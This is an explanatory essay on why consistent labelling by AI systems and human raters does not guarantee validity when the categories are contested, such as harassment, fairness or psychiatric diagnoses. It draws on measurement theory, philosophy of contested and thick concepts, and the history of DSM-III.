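# Reliability without validity when AI applies contested categories

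## Reliability and validity, and why the first does not give the second

A measuring procedure is reliable to the degree that repeating it, or using a parallel version of it, gives the same result. It is valid to the degree that its results measure what its users think they measure and support the conclusions people draw from them. Psychologists developed this distinction for school tests and personality questionnaires. It now also applies to AI systems, which companies, clinics and researchers use to sort people and texts into categories such as depression, hate speech or moral wrongness. Informed people dispute where those categories begin and end, and some dispute whether they exist at all. An AI system can still apply such a category very consistently, and people can easily mistake that consistency for correctness.

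Suppose a forum removes abusive posts with a program that flags every post containing an insult from a fixed list. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 posts are truly abusive, leaving aside for now how anyone could know this. The program flags 100 posts, of which 30 are abusive. The other 70 either quote an insult to complain about it or use one between friends. The program also misses 70 abusive posts, whose writers threatened or humiliated someone in ordinary words. It flags the same 100 posts every time it runs on this set, but 70 of those flags are wrong about abusiveness. Abusiveness is the construct here, which means the thing the label stands for, as distinct from the procedure that assigns the label.

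Operators now often give such work to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write a prompt containing a definition of the category, the item to classify and the permitted answers. The model then computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. To produce the label, the software takes the most probable piece or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

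An LLM judge is an LLM that labels or grades text in place of a human rater. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note that the judge may also be given a reference answer for comparison, and may return a score, a ranking or an explanation along with the label. They observe that researchers have mostly studied whether these judges are consistent, and much less whether they are valid.

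### Kinds of reliability

A claim that a classifier is reliable is incomplete until it names what varied between one application and the next.

Reliability across runs, or test–retest reliability, is how consistent an instrument's results are when it is applied to the same case again. For an LLM, it depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable word, so agreement between runs is nearly perfect. Lin (2025) writes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of LLM research in psychology, that this setting may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

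LLMs can be more consistent than people when they repeat a task. For *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators scored how much each section of 50 research papers contributed to the whole, and did so twice. Their two rounds agreed well, but two rounds by Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed even better. The paper warns that this difference doesn't show the model was more accurate, since a model can repeat the same bias in every run.

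Reliability across wordings, or parallel-forms reliability, is stability when the instruction or the case is rephrased without changing its meaning. LLMs have often done badly on this. Lin reports an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas in which changing the names of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A model can also give the same answer every time to one version of a question and a different answer to another version. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* describes a question about the volume of fluid that should follow a dose of epinephrine. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered it incorrectly in all three English runs and correctly in all three Chinese runs. Repeating only the English version would have made the model look perfectly stable. Zhu (2026),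 in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that agreement between repeated samples at one prompt measures the noise in the model's choice of words. Finding out whether the decisions depend on the phrasing of the instruction requires varying that phrasing.

Reliability across raters is agreement between different judges of the same cases. The judges may be people, models or a mixture. Researchers should state which, because two models with similar training can agree for reasons that would not apply to two strangers.

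Internal consistency is the degree to which the items that make up a score, such as ten points on a judge's checklist, rise and fall together. Researchers like it because it needs only one run and no correct answers, but it can be badly misleading for an LLM judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists, having built the answers so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. On the 180 answers for which the model returned usable verdicts, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points, nearly always by accepting something that was absent, but these errors barely changed the coefficient. When Zhu held that error rate fixed in simulations and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from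 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflected a property of the answers rather than the judge's reliability.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warned that high internal consistency may lower validity. A ten-point checklist for abuse in which every point concerned swearing would be very consistent internally, but it would miss threats.

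### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages of agreement run high whenever a category is rare, because two raters who both answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time. Kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The results for the forum's posts are as follows.

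| | Truly abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two runs of the word list agree on every post, so observed agreement is 1. Each run flags 10% of posts, so by chance both would flag a post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 1.

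The list matches the truth on 30 abusive posts and 830 harmless ones, so raw agreement is 86%, which looks high. The share of posts that are truly abusive is also 10%, so chance agreement is again 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A program that flagged nothing would match the truth on 90% of posts and have a kappa of 0.

Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when raters nearly always agree, if one class is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that an LLM had put on the steps of 25 records of AI systems doing research. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. They judged nearly every label "correct", so their agreement could not be much higher than chance would predict. If two raters each mark 96% of items "correct", chance alone gives them about 92%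 agreement. A low kappa in such cases is little evidence that the raters were careless, and it is best read alongside the raw agreement and the frequency of each class.

Measured reliability also depends on the choice of coefficient. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had several models score short clinical summaries five times. Every model looked consistent by the intraclass correlation, at 0.88 or above, but this coefficient stays high as long as differences between runs are small relative to differences between items. The same models ranged from 0.32 to 1.00 on a version of kappa that handles more than two ratings and counts only exact matches as agreement. Claude gave identical scores in every run, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had a high correlation but a weak kappa.

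Kappa can compare a classifier with its own second run, with another classifier or with a reference label, meaning the human or official label that evaluators treat as the right answer. The same calculation measures something very different in each case. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models with human reviewers on whether a medical trial's design could have distorted its result. On the current version of the rating tool, kappa lay between 0.06 and 0.13, too close to zero to rule out chance. The models agreed poorly with the reference labels, but kappa cannot show whether the models or the reviewers misjudged the trials.

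### A ceiling and no floor

Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind most of these coefficients, gives the exact relation between reliability and one common kind of evidence for validity. The theory splits each observed score into a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. Suppose that someone checks a measure X against a criterion Y, an outside result such as an expert's verdict or a later outcome. If the random errors in X and Y have nothing to do with each other, they add noise to both sides and nothing to the association between them, so that

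correlation of X and Y = correlation of their true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Because the correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Lin gives the case of a questionnaire with a test–retest reliability of 0.40 and a perfectly reliable criterion, where the highest correlation a study could expect to find is √0.40, about 0.63. If the criterion's reliability is 0.60, the limit drops to √0.24, about 0.49.

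An erratic classifier cannot correlate strongly with a criterion, and this is the sound reason for caring about reliability. But the formula sets no lower limit on the correlation. The word list has a run-to-run reliability of 1, so if the truth about each post is also fixed, the ceiling on their correlation is 1, yet the actual correlation is 0.22. A program that flagged every post with an even number of letters would also give the same results on every run, and its correlation with abusiveness would be close to zero.

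Reliability does not give validity because a "true score", despite its name, need not be correct. In the theory, it is the average result over endless repetitions of the same procedure, whatever that procedure responds to. The word list's true score for a post is whether the post contains a listed word. An error that recurs every time is part of the true score, so repetition will not expose it. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, therefore assign random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which steadily reads its maximum, so one learns very little about the water from the reading.

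Systematic errors can also do harm out of proportion to their number. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias a study without limit if its mistakes are related to the variables being studied. If a word list misses the insults of one dialect, its speakers will look more polite than they are, and a larger sample would only make the false finding look more certain.

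A better model does not necessarily help either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a system in which several AI agents worked together and an LLM judge looked for falsehoods in what they wrote. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so the judge also penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same mistake when scored in the original way. This was a shared error, a mistake that several raters make on the same cases, and it came from the question they all received. Shared error also breaks the assumption behind the ceiling, because a classifier and a criterion that make the same mistakes can correlate more strongly than their reliabilities would allow.

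### What makes a label valid

For many tasks, the natural way to test validity is to measure accuracy against a criterion. Lin holds that using an LLM to code text is mainly a matter of achieving such accuracy, along with robustness to prompt changes and well-calibrated probabilities. This works where people accept the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases where people do not. One of their examples is a test that claims to detect "compulsive rigidity" from the way a patient counts the dots in a drawing, with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one patient "rigid" even though he never counted the dots, explaining that the man was easy-going on the whole but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and nothing justifies ranking the psychiatrist's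 rating above the test.

They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. Validating a test means checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation alone would fit a measure of anxiety or a measure of academic ambition equally well. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The anxiety interpretation now looks strong and the ambition interpretation looks weak, although no single result served as the standard. When the construct is a diagnosis, psychiatrists call the relations they expect it to have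 validators.

The educational psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane redefined validity as a property of the inferences people draw from test scores, rather than of the test itself. The same score can support one conclusion but not another, so an interpretation has to be validated for a particular use. This view shaped the professional standards of the American testing associations. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that these standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score for its proposed use. For example, the word list's flags are far too inaccurate to justify banning a user, but they might still be good enough to track whether abuse on the forum rises or falls from year to year, provided that the pattern of mistakes stays the same.

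Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that all this had obscured a simple idea. In their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations and uses are evidence or consequences of validity, but validity itself depends on what produces the score. On this view, the ceiling described earlier limits what a study can demonstrate but not validity itself, since a noisy thermometer still responds to heat. The causal account also suggests an experiment, in which researchers alter a case and see whether the label changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires an LLM judge to show both invariance, meaning that its verdict holds when an edit leaves the construct alone, and construct sensitivity, meaning that its verdict changes when an edit changes the construct.

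The three accounts of validity lead to different verdicts on a measure of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists supposed burning bodies give off. A chemist might have weighed fuels before and after burning and reported the loss as phlogiston content. This measure would have done well by the network standard for a time, because charcoal burns almost wholly away, as the theory expected of a body rich in phlogiston. It would have done badly once chemists took seriously that metals gain weight when they burn. Under Messick and Kane's standard, the verdict depends on the inference. "This fuel will leave little ash" still has good support, whereas "this fuel contains much phlogiston" once had some support and lost it. The measure was never valid by the causal standard, because phlogiston does not exist and so could not have caused the readings. *The end of construct validity* uses the example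 to argue for the causal view, on the grounds that it is absurd for readings of phlogiston measures to have been valid and then become invalid when the theory fell. A defender of the older views can answer that only the degree of support from the evidence changed, and that anyone deciding whether to rely on a test has only the evidence to go on. Both arguments seem fair, which suggests that the two sides are partly using "validity" to mean different things.

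Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the nomological account when the question is whether a model can reason. The causal account requires that reasoning exist inside the model, which is hard to establish, and the inferential account gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. When a model is used as a classifier, the construct is a property of the post or patient being classified, so the doubt is about whether that property exists. If "abusive" covers threats, slurs and organised harassment that have no attribute in common, then on the causal account an abuse classifier has nothing to measure, even if moderators find its flags useful.

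Cronbach and Meehl recognized another problem with the network account, which is that "public validation is impossible" unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, and another includes repressed hostility. If a test detects repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second psychologist that it measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

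## Contested categories and what a correct label could be

Cronbach and Meehl's two psychologists could watch the same patient for a year, agree about everything he did, and still disagree about whether he was aggressive. Aggressiveness would then be a contested category, which means that informed people dispute its meaning, boundary or existence for reasons that more careful labelling would not remove. Many disagreements about labels are much shallower, but they all look the same in a spreadsheet of annotations, because each is a row in which two people chose different answers.

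### Why people disagree about a label

Consider a message that reads "I see you changed jobs". One moderator labels it harassment and another does not.

Annotators may disagree because they lack facts about the case. The same message can be harmless from an old classmate and alarming from a former partner whom the recipient has asked to stop writing. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a similar example, in which judging whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech requires knowing who wrote it. More information about the sender would end the disagreement. More labelled examples would not help if they also left out the sender, because a model trained on them could only learn how often such messages turn out to be harassment and guess accordingly.

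The term may also be vague in borderline cases. Both moderators may know the whole history and agree that harassment means persistent unwanted contact, but "persistent" has no exact threshold, so they may disagree about a sender who has written three times. The operator can set a cut-off at four messages, or train a model on enough examples to learn where annotators usually draw the line. Either step produces agreement by adding a threshold that the term itself did not have.

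Rival definitions cause disagreement about clear cases as well as marginal ones. One moderator may count only repeated contact, while the other also counts a single message if it is threatening enough. Chehbouni and colleagues found something similar in three papers that used LLM judges to score the "fluency" of summaries on the same benchmark. One used the benchmark's definition, which concerns whether individual sentences are grammatical and well written. Another used a different definition, and the third gave the judge none. A model can be trained to apply any of these definitions, but people have to choose which one it should apply or use two labels.

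Finally, the moderators may hold different values. Suppose they both define harassment as contact beyond what the recipient should have to tolerate, and a constituent sends a councillor an angry message every day. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much anger an elected official should tolerate. More facts can sometimes shift such disagreements, such as evidence that these messages drive people out of office. But a model trained on the majority's labels will only reproduce the majority's values, however many labels there are.

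Annotators also make plain mistakes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish errors, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from gaps in the instructions, gaps in the item, subjectivity, and the use of the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences. Managers often confuse these. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed low agreement on the workers and refused to pay large numbers of them, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to faulty instructions or items. To address subjectivity, they suggest better instructions. These can raise agreement, but when annotators disagree about values, the instructions do so by telling them whose values to apply.

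Reviewing annotators' disagreements can separate errors from real disagreement. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed the cases where their answers differed. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment, and the annotators usually recognised each other's interpretations as valid.

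### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the best-known account of disputes that remain even after this kind of care. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera agree about what those words mean, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art often disagree about the proper use of "work of art". In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that for some concepts such disputes are endless because no argument can settle them, yet reasonable because each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

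His model was an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call it the champions and try to convert the rest. Gallie drew five conditions from this example, which he then applied to real concepts such as democracy:

1. The concept credits something with a valued achievement. To call a government democratic is usually to praise it.
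2. The achievement is internally complex. Democracy involves the power of a majority to remove governments, equal access to office, and active participation by citizens.
3. People can rank these parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
4. The achievement is "open", meaning that changing circumstances can modify it in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

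Gallie himself raised the main objection that all five conditions could hold where people have merely confused two concepts. For example, one team might be good at fast bowling and the other at straight bowling, and the quarrel would end if their supporters used two words. He added two conditions to exclude such cases. Every use of the concept must derive from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties accept, such as an earlier team whose play they all try to carry on. It must also be plausible that continued competition between the parties develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

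This works for the skittles players, because Gallie could give them an exemplar. It is less convincing for his real examples. He admitted that art has several independent traditions rather than one exemplar, and that democracy's exemplar is a vague tradition of revolts and demands for equality. He also left open whether competition over the word "democracy" improves democracy or only inflames conflict.

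Ruben (2010), in *W.B. Gallie and Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains why it is hard to escape the objection that contested words are just ambiguous. If the parties mean different things by a word, it can be split in two. Defenders of Gallie have replied that the parties share one concept containing a term such as "reasonable" or "proper", and differ only in how they interpret that term. Ruben answers that such a concept is just vague, and that making it precise in each party's way produces two concepts again. He thinks Gallie's real subject was which of several groups is the true successor to a tradition.

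Splitting a label can be a practical way to test whether moderators are only disagreeing about a word. An operator could replace "harassment" with "repeated unwanted contact" and "single serious threat". If the moderators then stop arguing, the shared word had confused them. If they start arguing about which of the two should get a post removed, they disagree about how people ought to be treated, and new labels will not resolve that.

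Many of the categories that AI systems apply fit Gallie's first condition rather poorly. Harassment, for example, is not an achievement. Väyrynen argues in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* that the second, third and fourth conditions do not depend on evaluation. One day may bring hours of dull pain and another a few short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on how one weighs duration against intensity, and people can reasonably disagree about the weights, even though "painful" does not mean "bad". A diagnosis that combines several kinds of symptoms could be contestable in the same way, without disagreement about values.

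### How contested constructs entered machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas and the vocabulary of construct validity into machine learning. They use "essentially contested" more loosely than Gallie did, for any construct that people understand in several ways, some of which may conflict. A single measure is unlikely to capture all of such a construct. Some traditions in social science therefore require agreement on one understanding before anyone can validate a measure. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring, because people often need to measure contested things anyway.

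Their main example is fairness, particularly the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Several researchers then showed that a system like COMPAS cannot equalise both the error rates and the meaning of a high score if the groups reoffend at different rates.

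Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, a program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Will reoffend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80, or 10% |

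Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute over COMPAS was about which of these two kinds of equality matters more, although it looked like a technical disagreement about formulas. Presenting the dispute as mathematics hid that choice from the people it affected most.

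*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generative AI by separating debates about what a concept should cover from debates about how to measure it. To measure demeaning text, for instance, researchers would first choose the social groups and list the relevant patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals. They would then decide who or what should count the patterns. Someone with a disability could object at the first stage that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", without having to understand a classifier.

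Developers often skip that stage. According to Wallach and colleagues, two widely used tests for stereotyping left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that more than half used contested definitions or none.

### Thick terms

Words such as "cruel" and "abusive" are harder to define because they describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these thick terms, in contrast to thin terms such as "bad" and "wrong", which evaluate but describe very little. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act is selfish only if it involves putting oneself ahead of others.

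Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a term like "abusive" can be separated. If they can, "abusive" might mean something like "degrades another person" plus a negative judgement, and an operator could use a classifier for the descriptive part and make the judgement elsewhere.

Philippa Foot argued that for some thick terms, the description alone settles whether the term applies. She thought that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude. Critics object by applying the same reasoning to "lewd". People can notice an overt sexual display without condemning it. But if such a display is automatically lewd, and whatever is lewd is bad in some way, anyone who notices one has to condemn it.

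John McDowell argued that no neutral description covers the same cases as an evaluative term. If one did, an outsider could learn to apply a community's word to new cases without understanding the values behind it. McDowell thought this impossible. Someone who did not understand the sexual morality behind "lewd", for example, would not know which new acts the community would call lewd.

Even if McDowell is right about this, the two parts may still be distinct. Stephan Burton analyses a thick term as meaning "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance" of the described behaviour. On this view, the descriptive part of "selfish" is putting oneself first, but the context, rather than this description, settles which instances are bad enough to count.

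In practice, McDowell's and Burton's views both imply that a purely descriptive definition of "abusive" will probably cover some acts that competent speakers would not call abusive and miss others that they would. An LLM that predicted those speakers' usage well would not refute McDowell, because it would have learned from text full of their evaluations and so would not be the outsider he had in mind.

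### Four standards of correctness

A label can be correct in at least four senses. It can match a boundary that exists in the world regardless of how people classify things. It can follow a stated rule as written (rule fidelity). It can serve the purpose for which people created the category. It can also express a justified evaluation, though what justifies evaluations is a question for metaethics. The table applies these standards to a speed limit, a disease with a known cause, and harassment.

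| Standard | Speed limit of 50 km/h | Tuberculosis | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary in the world | The car's speed is a fact, but nothing in nature changes at 50 | The bacterium that causes the disease is present or absent | The messages and their effects are facts, but no known natural boundary separates harassment from everything else |
| Stated rule | Settles whether the driver was speeding | Not sufficient, because a test can miss an infection | Settles what a platform's policy covers, but not whether the policy is any good |
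| Stated purpose | Crash records can show that the limit is too high to prevent deaths | The label should guide treatment, which differs for people who carry the bacterium without being ill | The policy might fail to keep victims from leaving the platform |
| Justified evaluation | Matters for punishment, as when a driver is rushing someone to hospital | Barely applies, since having the disease is no ground for praise or blame | Central, because the label accuses the sender of a wrong |

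One standard clearly dominates for the speed limit and another for tuberculosis, but for harassment the standards can conflict. Suppose a platform defines harassment as four or more unwanted messages in a day, and someone sends two death threats. The label "not harassment" follows the rule, but it defeats any likely purpose of the policy and is indefensible as an evaluation. An accuracy score computed from reference labels that apply this rule measures only fidelity to the rule.

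Even when a prompt defines a criterion, someone needs to check that the LLM applies that definition. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLMs frequently relied on their own interpretation instead.

### Whether there is anything to be wrong about

A sceptic could reply that it makes no sense to ask whether labels from a contested category are valid. The argument would run as follows:

1. A label is mistaken only if it gets some fact about the case wrong.
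2. When informed people agree on everything else about a case and still dispute its category, no further fact settles whether it belongs.
3. So neither of the disputed labels can be mistaken.
4. To ask for validity is to ask that labels not be mistaken, so there is no point in asking for it here.
5. People can still want similar cases to receive the same label, and reliability provides this.
6. Reliability is therefore all that one can ask.

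Someone who believes in moral facts would reject the second premise, at least for moral categories. But the argument fails even if that premise is true, because a convention can fail to serve the purpose people adopted it for. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system, Universal Credit, that calculated monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would then count £2,000 as one month's wages and reduce the person's benefit. What counts as "monthly income" is partly a matter of convention, and the program applied its convention consistently, but it still denied money to people the benefit was supposed to help.

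People also draw factual conclusions from labels. Some American health programs offer extra help to the neediest patients, and use software that predicts needs from the cost of past care. Its developers could define "need" as cost, and then no score would be wrong by their definition. But anyone reading a high score will conclude that the patient is sicker. Jacobs and Wallach report research by Obermeyer and colleagues showing that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health, because equally needy patients had incurred very different costs in the past. Only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black. A judge who takes a COMPAS score as a prediction of crime makes a similar mistake. In COMPAS, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, but police sometimes arrest innocent people and many offenders escape arrest.

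The sceptic can say that these are failures of policy or interpretation, and that the labels themselves were not false. That may be right, but it abandons the sceptic's conclusion, because a label can then be judged by whether it serves its purpose and supports the inferences people draw from it. On Messick and Kane's account, validity means support for those inferences.

A better reply is that people also disagree about what a policy is for. A free-speech campaigner and a victims' advocate want different things from a harassment policy, but some definitions would serve neither of them. The four-message rule, for example, permits a death threat sent in a single message but penalises a woman who annoys her father by reminding him four times to take his medicine.

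The objection does hold for pure conventions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same, so only uniformity matters. Useful categories are often partly conventional too. If the evidence supports a speed limit somewhere between 45 and 55 km/h, the choice of 50 is arbitrary within that range, and drivers can ask for little more than even enforcement. Some harassment cases may be similar, where the facts are known, either label would serve the policy's purpose, and reasonable values support both. Consistency is then a good reason to stick with one label, but it doesn't show that cases on either side of the line are very different, just as a limit of 50 doesn't show that driving at 51 is dangerous and driving at 49 is safe.

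## How psychiatry gained agreement on diagnoses before validating them

In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III), which set many diagnostic boundaries partly by convention. It gave explicit criteria for each disorder, often including a minimum number of symptoms or a minimum duration. Its editors wanted psychiatrists who saw the same patient to give the same diagnosis, and they expected later research to make the diagnoses more valid. Psychiatrists now agree on diagnoses more often than they did, at least in research, but they still dispute whether most of the diagnoses are valid.

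### Disagreement before 1980

*The Development of the Feighner Criteria* describes studies from 1949 onwards in which two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than by chance. According to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, national statistics suggested that new cases of schizophrenia were about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales. Yet hospitals in England and Wales admitted new patients with manic-depressive psychosis, now called bipolar disorder, at nine times the American rate. Either the two populations had different illnesses or their psychiatrists used the diagnostic terms differently.

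In 1971, the British psychiatrist Robert Kendell and his colleagues reported showing videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. Everyone saw the same patients, so any difference between the countries had to come from the psychiatrists. The two groups disagreed severely about some patients. The American diagnosis of schizophrenia included part of what the British called depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

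The tapes showed that the two groups had different concepts of schizophrenia, but not whose concept was better. The difference mattered to patients because, as Hyman (2010) explains in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on which side of the Atlantic the psychiatrist had trained.

In 1974, the American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa to re-analyse the earlier studies of agreement. They found satisfactory agreement only for the broad categories of mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. Agreement was no better than fair for schizophrenia and poor for most other diagnoses, including the various kinds of depression.

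### Robins and Guze's tests of validity

Two psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, had already proposed a way to find out whether a diagnosis was valid. Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, describe the five kinds of evidence that Robins and Guze called for in 1970:

1. a clinical description, covering the symptoms, the kinds of people who develop them and what tends to set them off;
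2. laboratory findings, such as chemical or psychological tests;
3. criteria that exclude patients with other disorders;
4. follow-up studies, to see whether patients keep the same diagnosis and have a similar course of illness;
5. family studies, to see whether the disorder is more common among patients' relatives.

This was a practical version of Cronbach and Meehl's network, because a diagnosis gained support by predicting things other than the symptoms that defined it. Robins and Guze applied the tests to patients who had the symptoms of schizophrenia but a good prognosis. They concluded that these patients had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

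Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, identified a weakness in this reasoning. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of the same disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a "valid entity". But the rate would also be raised if proneness to the disorder varied continuously. The relatives of very tall people are more often very tall themselves, although no natural boundary separates the very tall from everyone else. Robins and Guze also attributed imperfect predictions to criteria that needed refining, but refinement would not have helped if no boundary existed between good-prognosis and poor-prognosis cases.

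Later genetic research complicated the family test further. Hyman describes a Scottish family in which relatives who had inherited the same risk, a chromosome rearrangement, had three different diagnoses: schizophrenia, recurrent major depression, and schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of psychotic and mood disorders. But Hyman also reports that the sibling of someone with schizophrenia has about a 9% risk of developing it, compared with 1% in the general population. That difference would be hard to explain if psychiatrists had simply invented schizophrenia, so it gives some support to the diagnosis, even though its boundaries remain doubtful.

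### How a criterion produces agreement

In the 1970s the St. Louis group published the Feighner criteria, a set of explicit criteria for about a dozen conditions. These included a category for undiagnosed illness, which Surís and colleagues say applied to as many as a third of the group's cases. Spitzer used the criteria as a model for a longer research list and then for DSM-III, whose development he led. There was some friction in the collaboration, and Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* reports that the St. Louis group considered reliability without validity meaningless.

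In *DSM-5* (Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues, 2013), a collection of psychiatrists' views, Charles Nemeroff and Daniel Weinberger defend Spitzer's approach. They write that before DSM-III, a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained. Explicit criteria made it much more likely that psychiatrists on opposite coasts of the United States would agree. They add that the approach was never meant to establish validity.

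The rule for schizophrenia shows how a criterion can produce agreement without any discovery about the illness. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness at some point in the patient's life. Hyman says the six-month figure had no empirical basis but was more precise than asking for "chronic" symptoms. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10) required only one month for what was meant to be the same illness.

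If a woman has had symptoms of schizophrenia for three months, two clinicians who follow DSM-III will agree that she does not have the disorder, and two who follow ICD-10 may agree that she does. Each pair would be perfectly reliable, so a study that compared clinicians only with colleagues who used the same manual would not reveal that the diagnosis depended on the manual.

The six-month rule removed the difference between the British and American figures. American psychiatrists had diagnosed both short-lived and chronic schizophrenia, and DSM-III dropped the short-lived form. Hyman notes that some patients may have benefited, because psychiatrists rediagnosed them with bipolar disorder and could then try lithium. The boundary could therefore be useful even though nobody had shown that schizophrenia begins at six months.

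A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, at least one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. 227 combinations of symptoms qualify. One patient might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another might have loss of interest, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts. They have the same diagnosis but share only fatigue. Hyman points out that this makes it hard to interpret research that treats people with major depression as a uniform group.

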